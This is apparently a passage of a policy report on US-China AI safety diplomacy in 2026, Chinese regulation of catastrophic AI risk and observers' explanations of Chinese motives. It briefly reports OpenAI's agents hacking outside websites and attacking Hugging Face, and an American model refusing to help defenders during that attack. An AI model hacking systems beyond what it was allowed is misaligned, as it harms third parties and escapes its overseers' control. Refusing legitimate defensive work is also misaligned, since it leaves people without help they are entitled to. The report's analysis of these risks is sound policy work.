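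Xi's state visit followed within days and produced the most concrete written results so far. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) compares the two governments' texts. Both include a regular dialogue on risks and benefits and a communication channel for AI incidents. The American text puts the next exchange "by November" and the Chinese text "in November". The American text also uses "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI, throughout. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports the White House's claim that both leaders had agreed on that term, but the Chinese text kept "AI".

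The incident channel could matter in a crisis. If an American AI agent broke into a Chinese power company's network, Beijing would need to know quickly whether this was an attack or an accident. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, said it is unclear how either government would reassure the other in such a case. He had in mind the incidents in which OpenAI's agents hacked into outside websites.

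The channel's usefulness depends on details that neither government had published by mid-November. Stephen Wu, an investor, asked whether an "incident" would include a stolen model, an AI-enabled break-in or a market crash, and who would be at each end of the line. Bessent said either side should be able to promptly warn the other about serious incidents involving its models. But public statements did not specify who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). A government that has to decide during a crisis whether an event qualifies will probably report late or not at all.

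Bessent expected the two sides to use the November exchange to share best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement "firmly in command". The Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News reported that the governments had scheduled the exchange for 27 November, again as part of the trade consultations.

Xi and Trump met first, in Shenzhen on 19 November. The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), has one sentence on AI, in which Xi called for more communication and coordination to guard against safety risks and keep AI under human control. The account does not mention the dialogue or the incident channel.

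The next day, Bessent went further, telling CNBC that the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions and that AI should not take major military action autonomously, as Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* reports. If he is right, the leaders extended the Lima understanding well beyond nuclear weapons. However, VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* found no such agreement in any written statement after the talks. Bessent's account is one side's oral summary, so China could describe the conversation differently, and nobody has defined a "major" military action.

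Trump's position was unclear. He said that both leaders wanted regulations, according to a Fox News report that Mint cites. At the Shenzhen summit he also said he opposed "any form of globalist regulation", and Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) led with the contrast between the two men. Xi risks little by calling for safety cooperation while the United States declines binding rules, because China doesn't have to show whether it would follow through.

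The same week, the US government moved to restrict Chinese companies' remote access to advanced AI chips. Xi and Trump were still on course to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

Asia Society argued that each government's choice of who would lead the dialogue would signal how it sees the problem. Both chose their trade negotiators. This gives the dialogue the attention of two very senior officials, but it also ties AI safety to tariffs and chips, so a dispute over either could stall the talks. The technical experts, in CnAISDA's member institutions in China and CAISI in the United States, have no authority to make commitments. Asia Society finds this "expertise-authority gap" in both countries. It found no Chinese body with a clear mandate to evaluate frontier risks,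 though many, from the cyberspace regulator to the army, have a stake in AI.

It suggests chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse as an early topic, because neither government wants such capabilities to spread to third parties. Hacking is a more awkward topic because the United States accuses China of breaking into American infrastructure. This reasoning seems sound, but the domestic trend in both countries is toward hacking, which is the focus of American testing under the June order and of the proposed Chinese export controls.

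### How concrete each kind of document is

| Document | Legal force | Weapons | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interim Measures and the content standard | Companies must comply before a public launch in China | Not among the 31 risks | Not among the 31 risks |
| Cybersecurity Law amendment | Binding, but the AI article gives tasks only to the state | Not named | Not named |
| AI Safety Governance Framework | None | Nuclear, biological and chemical misuse, with advice on training data | Self-replication and seizure of power, with advice on circuit breakers |
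| Draft guide on OpenClaw | None | Not a subject | Touched indirectly, through secure set-up |
| Politburo session, April 2025 | Political direction to officials | Not named in the official account | General call for AI that is safe, reliable and controllable |
| Xi's statements, July–November 2026 | Political direction to officials | Not named in the Shenzhen account | Named, without a method |
| US–China texts, September 2026 | Political agreement | "Risks" in general | "Risks" in general |

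The most detailed descriptions of catastrophe are in a document that companies don't have to follow. Xi's speeches mention loss of control but set no tests, and the rules that carry consequences for companies omit both dangers. The gap between describing a risk and regulating it is smallest for hacking, where binding export controls are under consideration.

Chinese legal scholars have proposed rules for extreme AI risks. In early 2026, scholars at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences outlined changes to their model AI law that would require developers to monitor and assess "extreme safety risks" throughout a model's life, and to take technical measures against catastrophes caused by loss of control or cascading failures. A group at the China University of Political Science and Law called for early-warning mechanisms, emergency procedures and accountability for extreme risks. According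 to AI Safety in China, which summarised both proposals, such risks were now more likely to feature in a national AI law, but it was unclear whether or when the government would pass one.

Regulators could already add a bank of biology and chemistry questions to the existing standard and require companies to pass it before their next launch. This would be quick and inexpensive, and would test a chatbot's refusals reasonably well, but it would do nothing about open-source models, which companies publish as files. Liao Huijiao and Zhang Taolüe, of Tongji University's law school, found that China lacks adequate ways to assess the risks of these models or track how they spread. They proposed a permanent assessment centre that would sort models into three levels of risk, with the highest for very capable models that could do serious harm in malicious hands. They did not think open-source models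 urgently needed regulating yet, but warned that a jump in capabilities could quickly change this.

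## How observers explain these steps

Observers mostly agree about what Chinese companies and officials have done about catastrophic risk, but not about why. Some think scientists' fears reached the leadership. Others think the government wanted a place in international talks, that companies sign whatever their regulators favour, or that China needs foreigners to trust its models. All four explanations can be partly true, because a professor, a diplomat and a sales director may back the same pledge for different reasons. But the explanations lead to different expectations about what will happen when safety conflicts with other goals.

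### Concern carried by scientists

One explanation is that a small group of Chinese scientists came to fear catastrophic risks, partly through contact with foreign colleagues, and then persuaded officials. Its most careful proponents are Sheehan, and Singer and colleagues. The explanation holds only if the scientists are sincere, have access to people in power, and change what those people do.

There is good evidence that these steps reflect sincere concern about safety. Chinese researchers built SALAD-Bench, which tests whether models help with chemical, biological and nuclear threats, although no official required such tests. The concern also extends beyond the professors who sign statements with Western colleagues. *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* profiles Huang Tiejun, Zhou Bowen and Zhang Bo, who have been among the most vocal scientists on safety but receive less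 coverage abroad. Huang and Zhou head the state-backed laboratories in Beijing and Shanghai.

Singer and colleagues think CnAISDA's experts may also be influencing China's top leaders. They say academics are often the main route by which policy ideas reach the leadership, and they read the language of the April 2025 Politburo session as a possible sign of this influence.

It is much harder to show that the scientists changed what officials do. After the Party's July 2024 decision called for an AI safety supervision system, a senior official in Jiangsu province used the scientists' vocabulary in the *People's Daily*, writing that China needed research on "frontier safety technology". But the official explanation of the decision, written to guide other officials, mentioned employment, privacy and the norms of international relations and did not use that vocabulary.

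The most optimistic reading is *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that wants an international agreement to halt the development of superintelligence. The paper collects statements such as Xi's call in July 2026 to "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control" and the 2023 remark by China's ambassador to the United Nations that humans must be able to press a "stop button". These are statements, not actions, and many were for foreign audiences. MIRI's proposal also depends on China being willing to cooperate, and the paper dates CnAISDA's launch four months late. Still, the statements show that Chinese leaders know the argument about loss of control and are willing to repeat it, which was less clear in 2023.

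### A seat in international talks

Singer and colleagues think the experts behind CnAISDA are sincerely worried, and that the government backed it mainly to take part in global discussions. For Party leaders, they write, the association is a "passport to important conversations". In a later article for AI Frontiers, they called frontier safety "a secondary priority" to AI development and economic growth, both at home and abroad.

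Diplomacy explains several odd features of CnAISDA, including its launch in Paris, its English-only website and its lack of staff. It may also explain why companies signed a domestic pledge when they could have signed the Seoul Commitments. Singer says China tends to launch its own version of an international idea, in the Party's vocabulary, shortly before joining the international one. For example, it announced its Global AI Governance Initiative two weeks before it signed the Bletchley Declaration. He argues that an idea needs Chinese roots to last in Chinese politics, so a domestic version can be a step towards adopting the original. However, Chinese companies did not go on to sign the Seoul Commitments in the numbers expected.

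China has since become less dependent on invitations. On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed the founding agreement of the World AI Cooperation Organization, none of them a major Western democracy.

The diplomatic explanation fits almost any circumstances. China had a reason to join discussions of AI safety while Washington cared about the subject, and when the Trump administration lost interest in 2025, Singer and colleagues saw a gap in leadership that China could partly fill. Continued activity is therefore weak evidence for or against diplomacy as the motive. Diplomacy also does not explain work that foreigners were unlikely to notice, such as DeepSeek's reported internal tests.

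### Compliance with what regulators want

Alvin Wang Graylin of the Asia Society gave the plainest account of this view after talking to participants at WAIC in July 2026. Graylin and colleagues report that Chinese frontier laboratories generally treat safety as a compliance obligation, not a research priority of their own, and that developers follow the government's rules and already find them burdensome. People close to the regulators told him that safety meant security and control of information. Misuse involving weapons received comparatively little attention, and loss of control was largely absent from the laboratories' priorities, though some safety institutions were taking more interest in it.

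Graylin bases his finding on conversations at a conference, but he does not name the people or say how many he spoke to. Paul Triolo, his co-author, was more hopeful after the same event. He reported a leading safety researcher's quip that Xi's remarks on the subject "could have been written by me". The two accounts are compatible because Triolo focused on evaluators and Graylin on developers.

In July 2025, Alex Colville reported for China Media Project that ten of the seventeen original signatories had contributed to the cyberspace regulator's generative AI standards. Drafting had begun by February 2024, so the companies knew what the state meant by safety when they signed that December. He also asked Chinese models, in English, to recommend Uyghur cultural exchange programmes. The models from Zhipu and DeepSeek recommended none and praised the government's work, while Alibaba's suggested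 some along with official talking points.

Colville shows that these companies build political control into their products under the name of safety, but not that they care about nothing else. Two scientists who contributed to the standards had also written a paper on international AI safety with Singer and Sheehan, so the same people can work on both kinds of safety.

Compliance also does not explain some of the developers' behaviour. Far more AI services have passed registration than the pledge has signatories, so signing is evidently not required to do business. No known rule required Z.ai to withhold the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks.

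If the compliance explanation is right, a rule on weapons or loss of control would change companies' behaviour faster than any pledge. Such a rule may already be coming. Lee and Hedlin wrote in an October 2026 column, *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA*, that the cyberspace regulator had recently demanded safety tests, traceable models and protection against loss of control. Their single sentence on this does not make clear which models the demand covers or what happens to a company that ignores it. If it binds frontier developers, it goes well beyond the content rules that have governed them until now.

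### Do chip controls explain the thin testing?

Several of the people Graylin met blamed Washington's export controls, saying that a laboratory short of computing power is more likely to cut corners on testing. They argued that Americans would supply more chips if they really cared about safety.

This explanation has some merit. Safety teams compete with model builders for the same machines, and a small company will usually put training first. ByteDance's promise of computing power to its new safety department suggests that access to it matters for safety work. Graylin's contacts also said that adapting models to Chinese chips takes engineering time, which leaves less for other work.

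But the claim does not explain most of the gap. Graylin and colleagues describe the shortage as a "managed condition" and report that Chinese developers still train frontier models largely on Nvidia's advanced chips, through partners abroad. A company with enough computing power to train such a model can probably also run benchmark questions on it. Testing agents on long tasks takes more computing power, as does fine-tuning a model to see what an attacker could get out of it, but Graylin and colleagues give no figures for either.

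US chip controls do not restrict xAI or Mistral in the way they restrict Chinese firms, but both also did badly on risk assessment in the Future of Life Institute's index, where xAI got a D- and Mistral an F. Alibaba, which has a large cloud business, got the same F as DeepSeek. If chips were the main constraint, one would expect Alibaba to do better than DeepSeek.

Much of what is missing needs no chips. A company can publish a threshold, the results it already has, or a description of who may stop a release. Human uplift studies mostly require volunteers and laboratory staff. The people who blame chip shortages also want more chips, so they have an interest in the argument. It would become more persuasive if Washington succeeds in cutting off remote access to chips abroad, which it began trying to do in November 2026.

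### Trust in Chinese models abroad

One explanation is commercial, since foreign buyers who fear that a Chinese model is unsafe may choose another. According to Graylin and colleagues, Chinese customers pay little for text models, and foreign demand has become the main source of growth for Chinese laboratories. Kristy Loke, a researcher who contributed to the same report, reads Xi's speech at WAIC 2026 as a bid to make China a trustworthy and fairly cheap supplier of AI to the world.

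The state has a similar interest because Chinese officials present open models as an alternative to American restrictions, and a serious accident involving one would make that alternative less appealing. Graylin reports that DeepSeek is now partly state-owned and that its valuation depends partly on its brand as a national champion. DeepSeek's safety record therefore affects the state's reputation as well as its own.

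However, companies that wanted foreign trust would probably take easy opportunities to earn it. Alibaba and DeepSeek did not answer the Future of Life Institute's survey, and Chinese developers publish few safety results in any language. They may have judged that buyers do not care about safety. Use of DeepSeek's models grew sharply in 2025 despite their weak safeguards, presumably because they were cheap, capable and easy to modify.

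Some buyers even want fewer safeguards, because refusals that protect the public can also leave users without help in an emergency. Loke recounts that during the July 2026 attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, defenders turned to Z.ai's GLM-5.2 after an American model refused to help. The market may therefore reward Chinese companies for reliability and low prices but not for caution about biological weapons.

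### What each explanation predicts

The table lists what one would expect to see if each motive were the main one. The predictions are inferences from each explanation's premises, and the proponents did not state them in this form.

| | Scientists' concern | Seat in talks | Compliance | Trust abroad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spending on tests | Grows, and covers weapons and loss of control even without publicity | Goes to institutes that meet foreign counterparts | Follows the regulator's list of risks | Goes to tests that foreign buyers notice |
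| Delayed releases | Real delays, some of them permanent | None needed | Only when a regulator objects or seems about to | Short and well publicised |
| Published thresholds | Companies publish their own and apply them | Institutes publish them, and companies need not adopt them | Appear once a standard demands them | Companies publish them in English |
| Binding rules | Extend to weapons and loss of control | Few at home, many proposals abroad | Come first, and companies then adjust | Certify models without blocking open release |
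| Chinese and English texts | Name the same dangers | English stresses safety and cooperation more | Chinese follows the wording of domestic rules | English stresses reliability and trust |

The Shanghai framework does not show whether concern or diplomacy mattered more, because a research institute could publish a threshold for either reason. Diplomacy would be a much less plausible explanation if a company applied a threshold to its own model even though this put it at a disadvantage. Z.ai's two-week delay does not settle the question either, but a cancelled release would be strong evidence of concern.

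Comparisons of the Chinese and English texts support more than one explanation. CnAISDA's Paris initiative mentions existential risk in both languages, which fits the explanation that these steps reflect concern about AI risk. The English preamble to the 2025 Commitments Framework is worded to win foreign trust, while the Chinese one is not, which fits the two explanations that focus on foreign audiences.

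Spending on tests would be the most informative indicator of why companies take these steps, because unpublished tests do not improve a company's reputation. It also has the least public evidence, because Chinese companies do not publish their safety budgets.

### How Western companies have kept their pledges

Chinese companies' weak record proves little about their motives if companies elsewhere behave the same way. By November 2025, none of the three Chinese signatories of the Seoul Commitments had published the safety framework they promised, and neither had five of the seventeen non-Chinese signatories. The Chinese record is worse, but three companies are a small sample.

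Western companies have also gone back on published promises. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Some American companies that have weakened such pledges now make a pause depend on what competitors do, and reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's index called the retreat a "moving goalpost". Anthropic and OpenAI have since said they support having the option of a coordinated slowdown, but neither offered to slow down first.

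Western developers are also motivated by compliance. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published or updated fuller safety frameworks as legal deadlines in the European Union and American states approached. That timing does not prove that Anthropic's researchers are indifferent to catastrophe, and the same standard should apply to a Chinese company that acts when a regulator is watching.

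The American government does not make up for what companies leave undone either. Lee and Hedlin point out that no federal law specifically requires AI companies to report safety incidents or dangerous capabilities to the government. They put the annual budget of CAISI, the federal testing centre, at $15 million, compared with almost $90 million for Britain's institute. In June 2026, administration officials told CAISI to pause publishing its model evaluations, according to press reports cited by Asia Society.

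The two records are still not equal. Outsiders could see Anthropic's retreat because Anthropic had published a specific promise, whereas a company that has promised only "realistic" baselines can lower them without anyone noticing. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk*, a forum post, describes leading American companies' steps as "commendable but insufficient" and calls for Chinese companies to match them by testing for dangerous capabilities before release and following published policies. That seems a fair summary of the gap between the two countries' leading companies. The gap is much smaller between Z.ai and xAI or Mistral, both of which score below Z.ai in the index.

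### How belief in a race colours the evidence

People who believe that the United States and China are racing for a decisive advantage can easily interpret each side's safety measures as tactics, and evidence would be unlikely to change their minds. A suspicious American can see a vague Chinese pledge as a sign that China will not hold back, and a Chinese call for restraint as an attempt to slow the leader. A suspicious Chinese official can see American warnings about open models as an attempt to protect American companies.

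Asia Society gives two examples of how safety work can create suspicion between the two countries. Chinese researchers argue that they need access to an AI system to assess its safety properly, which officials in Washington can easily take as a bid for sensitive technology. American laboratories work closely with their government on testing, which strengthens the impression in Beijing that they are becoming part of the national security state. A sincere safety programme would require both the access and the cooperation with government.

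The suspicions have some basis. Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, reports that former US officials argue safety talks would give Washington valuable insight into Beijing's advances and vulnerabilities. A Chinese negotiator who read that would have reason to disclose less. The Chinese side combines proposals for cooperation with requests to remove its companies from US trade lists. People whom Graylin met doubted that Washington would honour an agreement.

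Belief in a race also affects what companies do. American opponents of regulation argue that rules would let China win the race, and some Western pause pledges now depend on what competitors do, as does Moonshot's rule on hacking. If each company's restraint depends on what it expects from others, an unfairly pessimistic view of a competitor can make both companies' models less safe.

Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told The Straits Times that Trump's belief in an American lead gives him more room to approve talks. If Chan is right, the next strong Chinese model could weaken that belief and remove part of the basis for the talks. Loke thinks Beijing's commitment to openness implicitly rejects the idea that a lead of a few months is decisive. That commitment may not last, since news agencies reported in July 2026 that Chinese authorities were considering restrictions on exports of the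 country's most advanced models.

### Why mixed motives can still produce useful commitments

People often do useful things for selfish reasons. A restaurant may keep its kitchen clean only because it fears the inspector, but its customers are still less likely to fall ill. For safety, it matters whether the behaviour continues when the selfish reason weakens, and whether anybody can check.

Graylin applies this reasoning to Chinese offers of cooperation. He agrees with sceptics about Beijing's motives but not about the consequences. He thinks an arrangement is worth having if it improves on the present situation and gives each side a new way to verify what the other does. He suggests a shared vocabulary for AI incidents and a set of evaluations that both countries recognise. His precedent is the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement, in which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on rules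 to stop naval encounters from escalating, even though both navies expected to remain adversaries.

China's civil nuclear industry is a closer precedent because it involves domestic regulators. *Local Detours on a Narrow Path* notes that these regulators operate inside Party-led ministries and lack real independence. They still work alongside the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors visit under treaty. The system relies on competence, transparency and outside oversight, so no one has to establish what Chinese officials privately think about nuclear safety. AI is harder to inspect than a reactor, since a model's weights fit on portable storage and a dangerous capability may not show up in a test. But several of the people Graylin met raised, unprompted, the idea of a comparable international standard for AI evaluation.

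A commitment made for show can also gain sincere supporters. CnAISDA gave scientists worried about AI safety a government-backed platform, even if officials mainly wanted a presence abroad. ByteDance's safety department will employ people whose careers depend on finding problems, whatever the company's reasons for hiring them.

A company's motives matter more when its commitment leaves room for judgement. A company worried about its reputation may stop keeping its commitment when journalists lose interest, one concerned with compliance may do only what the rule requires, and one whose leaders fear a catastrophe may still give in to investors. Motives matter much less if the company has published the test result that would stop a release and an outside tester can run the same test. The December 2024 Commitments leave these choices to each company, so their effect depends heavily on what company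 leaders want.
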